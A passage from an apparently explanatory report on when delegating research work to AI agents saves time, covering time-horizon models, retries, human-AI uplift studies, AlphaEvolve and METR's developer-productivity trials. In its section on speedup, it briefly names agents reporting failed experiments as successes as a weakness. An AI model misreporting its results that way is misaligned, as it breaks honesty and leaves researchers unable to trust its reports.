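| 19% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
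| 80% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 5.1 |

Each percentage point added to the agent's success rate saves her about five minutes, which is a larger share of the remaining time as the rate rises. Even a perfect agent would make her only 5.3 times as fast, because she would still spend 1.5 hours specifying and checking the work. Shorter tasks need more reliable agents if the overhead stays the same. With 1.5 hours of overhead on a two-hour task, the agent would have to succeed 75% of the time for her to break even.

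OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. With the overheads in the example, delegating an eight-hour task would have slowed the researcher down in March and made her 1.2 times as fast in October. Rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

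The rule probably understates how much time these agents save, because an agent that can't finish a task alone may still leave useful work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If rescuing a failed attempt took two hours instead of eight, the speedup at a 35% success rate would be 2.9.

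### Failures that checking misses

So far the researcher has caught every failure. Suppose instead that checking misses a share m of them, and that each missed failure eventually costs L hours, including the repair. Her expected time becomes:

expected time = s + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)h + mL]

In AI research L can be very large, because a bug in training code can ruin a run that uses a lot of computing power. If an hour of the researcher's time is worth $250, a mistake that wastes $200,000 of computing is equivalent to losing 800 hours. The next table is for the same eight-hour task, on the assumption that checking misses one failure in ten.

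| Cost of a missed failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 19% |
| 80 hours | 57% |
| 200 hours | 76% |
| 800 hours | 93% |

An agent with an 80% success rate would make a researcher 2.6 times as fast if she caught every failure. But if each failure she missed wasted 800 hours, the same agent would raise the expected time for the task from 8 hours to 19. A second hour of checking that halved the share of failures she missed would only lower the success rate needed to save time from 93% to 88%.

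People also make time-consuming mistakes, so the agent's error rate should be compared with the researcher's own. If she had a 1% chance of losing 800 hours to a mistake whenever she did the task herself, the reliability threshold for delegating would fall from 93% to about 85%.

The average time lost to a missed failure is hard to estimate from experience. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose 99 of every 100 missed failures waste eight hours each and the other wastes 8,000. The average is 88 hours, but a team that had experienced 50 missed failures would probably have seen only the eight-hour kind and would set its reliability threshold much too low.

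### Chained steps and Ord's half-life

An early mistake in a long task can ruin everything after it. If an agent has probability p of succeeding at each of n steps, independently of the other steps, and cannot recover from an error, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. For a task with 20 steps, a success rate of 90% per step gives a 12% chance of completing the task, 95% gives 36%, and 99% gives 82%.

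Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data on time horizons. His model has a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines exponentially, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 2^(−t / T)

Here t is the human time for the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time at one day's work succeeds a quarter of the time at two. The horizon at any other success rate q is a fixed fraction of T:

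horizon at q = T × ln q / ln 0.5

If an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, its time horizon at 80% success is about a third of its horizon at 50%. The fraction is about a seventh for 90% success and a seventieth for 99%, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. Ord found that this exponential curve fitted METR's results for six agents roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two.

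People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that averaging people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

Ord abandoned the hypothesis for AI agents in 2026 after further analyses of the data, concluding that their failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the horizon data can't establish this either. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks have higher rates than others, the long tasks on which agents succeed will mostly be those with lower rates. The combined curve then flattens as it would if agents became more reliable as they worked. Any METR-style curve whose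 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could arise this way.

Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one, using 100 chains of simple calculations. Each chain had a 24-step and a 48-step version that began identically. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The gap was twice as large for a second model on chains of 48 and 96 steps. The main cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Both models are far weaker than those that laboratories use for research, and the task was arithmetic rather than research, but the result suggests that multiplying success rates from short tasks can overestimate success on long ones.

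### Horizons at 80% and 99%

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate would imply. Under Ord's constant-rate model, the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, as relayed on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a factor of 5.5.

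The shape of the curve matters more at higher success rates. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The table extrapolates from a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the longest METR had found for a public model by November 2026. The last two rows use the type of curve METR fits.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
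|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| METR's curve, 80% horizon a sixth of the 50% horizon | 4.5 hours | 4 minutes |

An agent with a headline 50% horizon of more than three working days might therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes. But the 99% horizon may grow fairly quickly. In METR's 2025 data, 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about two to two and a half years after the 50% horizon.

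Success rates inside companies suggest much shorter horizons than the benchmarks do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that the 80% horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data on its own use of agents, and 41 times as long as those from Google's. A rough calculation from OpenAI's October success rates also supports a large gap. Those rates were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve of the form METR uses to those two points gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

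However, the two sides of Naam's comparison measure different things. OpenAI's rates count only tasks that agents finished without help, but an agent that needed one hint may still have saved most of the work. Some tasks that researchers assign may also be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate at every task length. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from an index rather than measured. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. For the delegation rule, a laboratory's own success rates are still the better guide, because they describe the work that its researchers hand over to agents.

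### Retries

If an automatic check can reliably recognise a correct result, an agent can try again when it fails. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds half the time would therefore reach 94% in four attempts, which would make it dependable but use some extra computing power.

However, an agent's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR ran GPT-5 several times on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success, a single attempt succeeds half the time across all the tasks. The chance of at least one success rises to only 65% with four attempts, and more attempts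 could not raise it above 67%. Other agents show a similar pattern. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases an agent's repeated runs at a task in METR's data all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

Retries lose their value even sooner when a person has to do the checking. Suppose the researcher in the example delegates an eight-hour task to an agent with GPT-5's pattern of results, and the first attempt fails. A second attempt takes her another hour to check, so it needs at least a one in eight chance of success to be worthwhile. After the first failure, the task is more likely to be among the third that the agent always fails, and the chance that a second attempt succeeds is one in six, so the retry is just worth it. If it fails too, a third attempt has a one in ten chance, and she should do the task herself. Allowing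 one retry cuts her expected time from 5.5 hours to 5.3, compared with 4 if the attempts were independent.

A researcher can learn to recognise the tasks an agent consistently fails. With three tasks, one from each group, she would spend 16.5 hours if she delegated them all and 15 if she kept the one the agent consistently fails. The more time a missed failure wastes, the more it helps to know in advance which tasks to keep.

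### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Average accuracy does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or unpredictably on all of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, proposes separate measures for four aspects of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

To measure consistency, an evaluator runs each task several times and records the agent's success rate, p. The score for the task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's overall consistency is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always solves one half of a suite and never the other therefore has a consistency of 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task has a consistency of 0, although both have an accuracy of 50%.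 GPT-5's pattern of thirds would score about 0.67. High consistency doesn't make an agent reliable, since one that always fails also scores 1, but consistency indicates whether retries are likely to help.

One measure of robustness is accuracy when tools fail divided by accuracy under normal conditions. Safety measures include the share of tasks the agent completes without breaking rules, such as a ban on destructive operations. This share is the closest measure to the problem of the spoiled training run, although the violation rate also has to be combined with how much damage each violation does.

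Predictability is the most useful of the four for deciding when to delegate. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's stated confidence with its actual success rate, and they test whether its confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. If an agent passed both tests, a researcher could check its low-confidence results closely and its high-confidence ones briefly, which would reduce her checking time without letting more failures through. Two agents with the same score on a task suite could therefore save her very different amounts of time.

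### Whether speedup jumps or rises smoothly

The delegation rule implies that the time an agent saves grows gradually as the agent improves past the break-even point. At that point, delegating a task takes the same expected time as doing it by hand, so a researcher who starts delegating gains nothing at first. The gain from no longer checking a type of result also starts at zero, because when the agent first becomes reliable enough for her to stop, the hour she saves only just covers the time she can expect to lose to the extra missed failures.

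The next table shows results for the eight-hour task for agents with increasingly long horizons. It uses METR's form of curve, with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier invented example. The last column assumes that checking misses one failure in ten and that each missed failure wastes 800 hours. A speedup of 1 means the researcher does the task herself.

| 50% horizon | Success rate on the task | Speedup if she catches every failure | Speedup if missed failures are costly |
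|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 23% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 32 hours | 77% | 2.4 | 1 |
| 128 hours | 92% | 3.7 | 1 |
| 512 hours | 97% | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 2,048 hours | 99% | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Serious failures delay the gain from delegating by several years at METR's 2025 rate of progress, or by about two years at the rate of late 2026. Once the gain begins, it grows over several further doublings. A laboratory's tasks also differ in length, in how hard they are to check and in how serious a mistake would be, so delegation starts to save time on different tasks at different times. This makes the total speedup smoother than the speedup on any one task. The rise could be steeper if the same weakness, such as agents reporting failed experiments as successes, held back many tasks and a new model corrected it.

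The amount of work that researchers delegate can jump after a small improvement in an agent's reliability. When an agent's success rate on a type of task rises from 18% to 20%, a researcher following the rule goes from delegating none of those tasks to delegating all of them, but saves almost no time. Rapid growth in the use of agents is therefore weak evidence of speedup. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. OpenAI attributes such increases partly to researchers' use of more expensive models.

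Speedup can also appear to jump when a forecaster plots it against the success rate on single steps instead of whole tasks. Suppose a suite tests single steps, and the eight-hour task consists of 20 of them in a row. As the score rises from 90% to 99%, the success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 82%, and the researcher goes from doing the task herself to finishing it 2.7 times as fast by delegating. Most of the speedup would come from those nine points, after the suite already looked nearly saturated.

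## Agents working alone and researchers working with AI

The delegation rule assumes that a researcher either hands over a whole task or does it all herself. Often she and an agent share the task, and the agent's score when it works alone is a poor predictor of how much sharing the task helps her.

An agent that reliably does the first six hours of an eight-hour task but always gets the rest wrong would score zero on such tasks when working alone. A researcher who can recognise which part is right and finish the task herself would need little more than two hours, so the agent would make her almost four times as fast. She can also correct the agent as it works and give it only tasks that suit it. But people can also waste a model's ability by describing the problem badly, rejecting a right answer, accepting a wrong one, or spending the time they save on supervision.

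To separate these effects, an experiment needs three conditions on the same problems: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, define two gains:

gain over people = average of (result together − result of people alone)

gain over AI = average of (result together − result of AI alone)

Uplift concerns the first gain. A task suite measures only the result of AI alone, which does not appear in that formula.

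### Coding and reproducing papers

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone, people working with AI and AI working alone on tasks from software development, machine learning engineering and data science. The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted two tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They solved 17 of 90 tasks alone and 28 of 90 with the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the same assistant without human input, solved 3 of 450.

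People solved 65% more tasks in a setup with a model that almost never succeeded alone. The model's partial work helps explain this, since it passed about 19% of the individual tests but rarely all the tests for a task. About half of the participants also adopted a fundamentally different approach that the model had proposed. However, Luo and colleagues selected tasks that models failed and built in work that people would find slow by hand. The result shows that substantial uplift is possible with a model that scores near zero alone, but not how common this is.

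CORE-Bench, a suite in which agents reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data, is at the other extreme. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected its faulty tasks and found that GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's Codex software at the highest reasoning setting, completed 38 of the remaining 39. In a small randomised experiment, five of the co-authors then made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, half with the same agent and half without any generative AI.

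Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. That is a far smaller gain than a score of 38 out of 39 would suggest at face value, since such a score leaves people only one task in 39. The true ratio is probably somewhat above 2.11, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. Session length also includes time when the agent was running on its own. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help after the evaluator started it, so a researcher with other work to do could have saved more of her own time than the ratio implies. Nadgir and colleagues did not establish whether the reproductions were correct, so the experiment measures only speed.

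A model's score also depends on the software that runs it. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning scored 95% on the suite in Codex but 51% in another agent program. A forecaster who had only the lower score would have badly underestimated what the model could do for someone using Codex.

### Members of the public and novices

The clearest case of people failing to benefit from a capable model comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Oxford researchers Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members mostly searched the internet or used their own knowledge.

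The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full scenario. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants then included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group did better. The chatbots did worse in conversation largely because people left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of what the model needed. Participants' final answers were worse still because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and the ones people chose were not much more likely to be right.

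Bean and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks could have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. Simulated users, played by a language model, did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the participants' results. This is direct evidence that both kinds of test predicted people's results poorly, although it comes from older models and people without medical training.

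Novices gained more in biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based problems from about 5% to 17%. On a test about human pathogens, their accuracy rose from 10% to 41%, matching the average for models working alone. The best model alone beat novices with AI on most of the other tests that compared them, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

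The benefit was smaller when the work was physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks in a laboratory. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of procedures, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest loss to a large gain. The study did not test AI alone, but leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology benchmarks.

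*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) compares two models on the same multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, using answers from 667 people. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39%. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The models' own scores differed by 32 points, but their uplift differed by only 8, too little to establish which model helped more.

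| Test and model | AI alone | Gain for people with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 12 points |
| Maths, physics and moral reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 16 points |
| Human pathogens, average of several models | 41% | 31 points |
| Maths, physics and moral reasoning, GPT-4o | 71% | 24 points |
| Naming medical conditions, average of three models | 95% | None |

These tests differ in their tasks and participants, so the rows do not form a single trend. They do show that a model's score when working alone gives almost no idea of how much people gain from using it, unless we also know who is using it and for what.

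### What carries over to expert researchers

AI researchers are unlikely to fail the way the Oxford participants did. They know which details of a problem matter, work with agents every day and can often run the code to check an answer. Their experiments also don't depend on manual lab skills. The evaluators in the CORE-Bench experiment, who all had master's degrees in data science, had little trouble getting the agent to do what it could do alone.

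But expertise does not guarantee good use of AI. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed data from six clinical settings and found that in each, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. The pattern is also common outside medicine. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers. On average, people with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 70th percentile. But in the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

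Results varied greatly between studies, and people did better with AI when they divided the work with it. Research offers many chances to do this. For example, the researcher can choose the question and the agent can write the code. People are likely to lose the most from using AI when they have to approve or overrule an answer they can't check. In the data on one-way AI advice that Riedl and Weidmann examined, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

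Agents give researchers little help in deciding when to trust them. Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in their CORE-Bench answers. The agents' average confidence was 32%, but they were right 93% of the time. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A researcher who relied on it would check far more answers than necessary and still not know which ones were likely to be wrong.

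Skill at working with AI also differs from skill at working without it. Riedl and Weidmann estimated the correlation between the two at 0.64 at most, and weaker performers gained more from AI than stronger ones. If the same holds in a laboratory, a trial with junior engineers could overstate how much AI helps the laboratory's best researchers, and two laboratories using the same model could benefit by different amounts.

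Whether a researcher and an agent together do better than the agent alone probably depends on the type of work. The researcher almost certainly helps with open-ended questions, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested produced papers that experts rejected outright. She may only slow the agent down when the task is to make a kernel faster, where a program can test every attempt.

### Contributions with little human work

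Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-documented early example of AI improving AI development more autonomously. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score each version, and the system uses the best versions to prompt the next round. People choose the problem and define the score, and the search then runs without them.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made a kernel used to train Gemini, the company's main language model, 23% faster. That shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising such a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

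Uplift on the task was therefore several-fold, but training time fell by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 70 independent savings of 1%. Such savings can accumulate quickly if each one takes little human effort, but a system that has already sped up the kernels that take the most time has less to gain from the rest.

A year later, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next generation of AI chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing cache (a computer's fast short-term memory), a job that had previously taken people months. The company chose which successes to present and does not report how often the search found nothing useful.

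Other organisations have since let agents work on AI development more directly. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly, and others that improved methods for training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Another system, AIDE², improves the tools and instructions that an automated research agent uses. It found seven improvements in eight days of unattended work, with the underlying language model unchanged, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI on a Chinese technology news site.

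All of these systems were given a score to improve. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, which suggests a broader role. OpenAI said this had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this work, and without knowing how much of it people did, outsiders cannot tell whether the model assisted researchers or worked autonomously.

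These examples also do not amount to a self-sustaining loop. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can retain useful changes to themselves and sometimes get better at making more, but that existing studies have not established that improvement reliably accelerates.

### Which measure matters as agents take over more work

While people do most of the work, the useful measure is how much AI improves on what people achieve alone. That measure becomes misleading as agents improve. In the six settings, giving clinicians AI would have looked successful in any trial that compared them only with unaided colleagues, although the AI did better without them. Once an agent can finish whole tasks, evaluators also need to test the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo propose keeping a person and an AI together only if the pair does better than either would alone.

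When agents work alone, their output depends directly on their success rate on real tasks and the number of copies a laboratory can run. Suppose an assistant cuts the time a researcher needs for each experiment from eight hours to four. She can do ten a week instead of five, but extra copies of the assistant add little because each experiment still takes four hours of her time. Now suppose that agents work unattended and only one attempt in ten succeeds, but a program reliably identifies the successes. A laboratory that runs 200 attempts a week gets 20 good results and uses almost none of the researcher's time. Despite their 10% success rate, the agents contribute more than the assistant that doubled her output, provided that the laboratory has enough computing power and the check is sound.

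The amount of human work behind each accepted result, rather than the share of work that involves AI, shows how far a laboratory has moved toward agents working alone. *Atria Dawn* (2026), the technical report for the AI model of that name, states that staff used AI in 713 of 739 recorded tasks during the model's development. They used it mainly to carry out and report work rather than to decide what to study. The developers also tracked how many actions agents took for each human prompt, but cautioned that a rising ratio does not show what the delegated work is worth. The survey on 虎嗅网 reports that at Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code submissions involve little human interaction.

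A laboratory can have agents improve kernels unattended while its researchers use the same model to help design experiments. To estimate the model's total effect, an evaluator would have to measure output per researcher hour for each kind of work, then determine how much each kind contributes to better models.

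## Experiments that measured capability and speed on the same tasks

In 2025 METR came close to comparing people alone, people with AI and AI alone on the same real software work. It timed open-source developers on their own tasks, then gave a sample of those tasks to an AI agent.

### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 real tasks on these projects, including bug fixes and new features. The tasks took two hours on average.

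Before starting, the developers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they chose, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or contributions, which AI can inflate without anyone getting more done. Defining the tasks before the random assignment avoided that problem.

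The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for task difficulty, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, the increase was 34%.

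The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They misjudged AI's effect even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. METR (2026) suspects that this result is why its own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group in a later survey.

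Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. METR asked 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI laboratories, to forecast the result and offered to pay more for accurate answers. On average, they predicted a 38% cut in time, which would have made the developers 1.6 times as fast. The developers instead worked at 0.84 times their usual speed. These forecasts are a rough test of whether people who know what models can do can also predict the effect on real work, and in this case the experts got the direction wrong.

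### Why the developers were slower

Using AI was optional, so developers who knew when it helped should have been at least as fast as without it. The slowdown must therefore be partly due to developers overestimating how much AI helped. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: this overoptimism, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and unwritten knowledge that the models lacked.

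AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew well or could do from memory. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and mostly lost the time they spent on the rest. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and started again by hand. Another explained that the model lacked information about the project's data, which would have shown that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. In screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The comparisons between subgroups of tasks use small samples, so they suggest causes but don't prove them.

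The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the rest, which weakens the objection that the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools. Becker and colleagues also saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These results leave open whether hundreds of hours of practice would have helped.

Developers may also have taken longer with AI because they did more work on each task. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than the others, although larger tasks should have slowed them more. The finished work was of similar quality with and without AI, and addressing reviewers' requests took about as long. Becker and colleagues still consider the role of this factor unclear, because they had to rely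 on developers' own reports of how much their tasks had grown.

Some developers said that being in an experiment made them overuse AI, and it is unclear from the data how much this affected the result. The same models might also have been more useful with better prompts or more computing power per task. The result therefore describes what developers achieved with the tools they had, and the models could have been capable of more.

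The slowdown also contrasts with earlier trials on artificial tasks, in which AI made people between 21% and 56% faster. In the trial with the largest effect, developers wrote a basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. Such tasks resemble those in a task suite, which suggests that results on them overstate the benefit for real work. But the earlier trials also used older models and developers who did not know the code, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

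### An agent alone on the trial's tasks

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) reports how an agent did on 18 of the trial's tasks without human help. The tasks came from two of the projects and had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two models that developers in the trial mainly used. METR scored the agent with tests hidden from it, which the human developers had written for their own solutions. METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

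The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), close to the success rate of about 43% that METR's time-horizon curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives for a 1.3-hour task. The benchmark therefore predicted quite well how often the agent would pass tests on real work.

Passing the tests was a poor guide to whether anyone could use the result. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions, and none was good enough to merge into the project as it stood. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a submission up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

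The trial and this follow-up together are the most direct public test of whether scores predict speed, because both concern the same tasks and largely the same model. Forecasters usually have to compare a benchmark score with a speedup measured on different work, with different people and often a different model, and any of these differences could explain a mismatch. Here, most of the mismatch must come from the difference between a model passing tests on its own and helping a person finish the job. Becker (2025), in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, likewise argues that understanding the two kinds of evidence requires looking at what each measurement rewards.

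METR suggests that automatic scoring helps explain how a model with a one-hour horizon could fail to speed up developers on tasks of about that length. But human review would not have predicted that developers in the trial would take 19% longer, either. A task that took 78 minutes by hand needed 42 minutes of repairs after the agent's attempt, so a developer would save time if writing instructions and reading the code took less than 36 minutes. If those steps took 18 minutes, she would finish in an hour, a saving of 23%.

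The repair times are rough guesses, and METR's reviewers could compare the agent's code with a finished human solution. Developers in the trial had to find the faults themselves and decide whether to fix them or start again. They also worked with the AI step by step and could lose time at each step. Even a score based on usable work leaves out the time people spend steering the AI, judging its output and working on attempts they abandon.

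The matched pair of studies has limits. The follow-up covered only 18 tasks, 15 of them from a single project, and METR chose tasks that came with good tests. Both projects have stricter standards than most software. METR also used a basic agent program, and a better one might have produced usable code. Most importantly, the pair covers only one generation of models, so it shows that a respectable score can coexist with a slowdown, but not how speed changes as scores rise.

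### The late-2025 trial and the missing developers

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second trial, started in August 2025, did not reliably measure AI's effect on developers' speed. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

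Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup. The change since the first trial is more informative. If the two trials are treated as independent, the ratio of completion time with AI to completion time without it fell by about 31% between the original group and the returning developers, with a rough interval of 5% to 50%. AI had probably become more helpful, although only ten of the original 16 developers returned.

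The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

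An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total time from 56 hours to 18.4, a reduction of 67%. If she submits only the eight shorter tasks, the trial will show a reduction of 10%.

The size of the bias depends on how much of the work is missing and how much AI helps with that work. METR thinks the bias is limited because the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. In the example, however, the missing tasks are also a minority, and they account for almost all the time saved.

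After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the measured average time without AI would be too short. Other developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

METR concluded that its estimates were likely lower bounds. It judged that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more. The bias is likely to grow as models improve, since more developers will refuse to work without them. In a series of such trials, measured speed would then rise more slowly with benchmark scores than real speed does.

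### Time savings from agent transcripts

METR (2026) tried a cheaper method that does not require anyone to work without AI. It used 5,305 transcripts of seven members of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. METR then estimated the time that the person had actually spent, by counting the ten-minute periods in which he or she typed at least one message:

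time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

The factors ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR regards them as soft upper bounds on how much more productive these people were, partly because people choose to use the agent for work it does well. If someone spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, the factor for the whole day is 2.5. The agent also makes it easy to do things that would otherwise not have been worth the effort. In a sample of eight finished pieces of work, tasks that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

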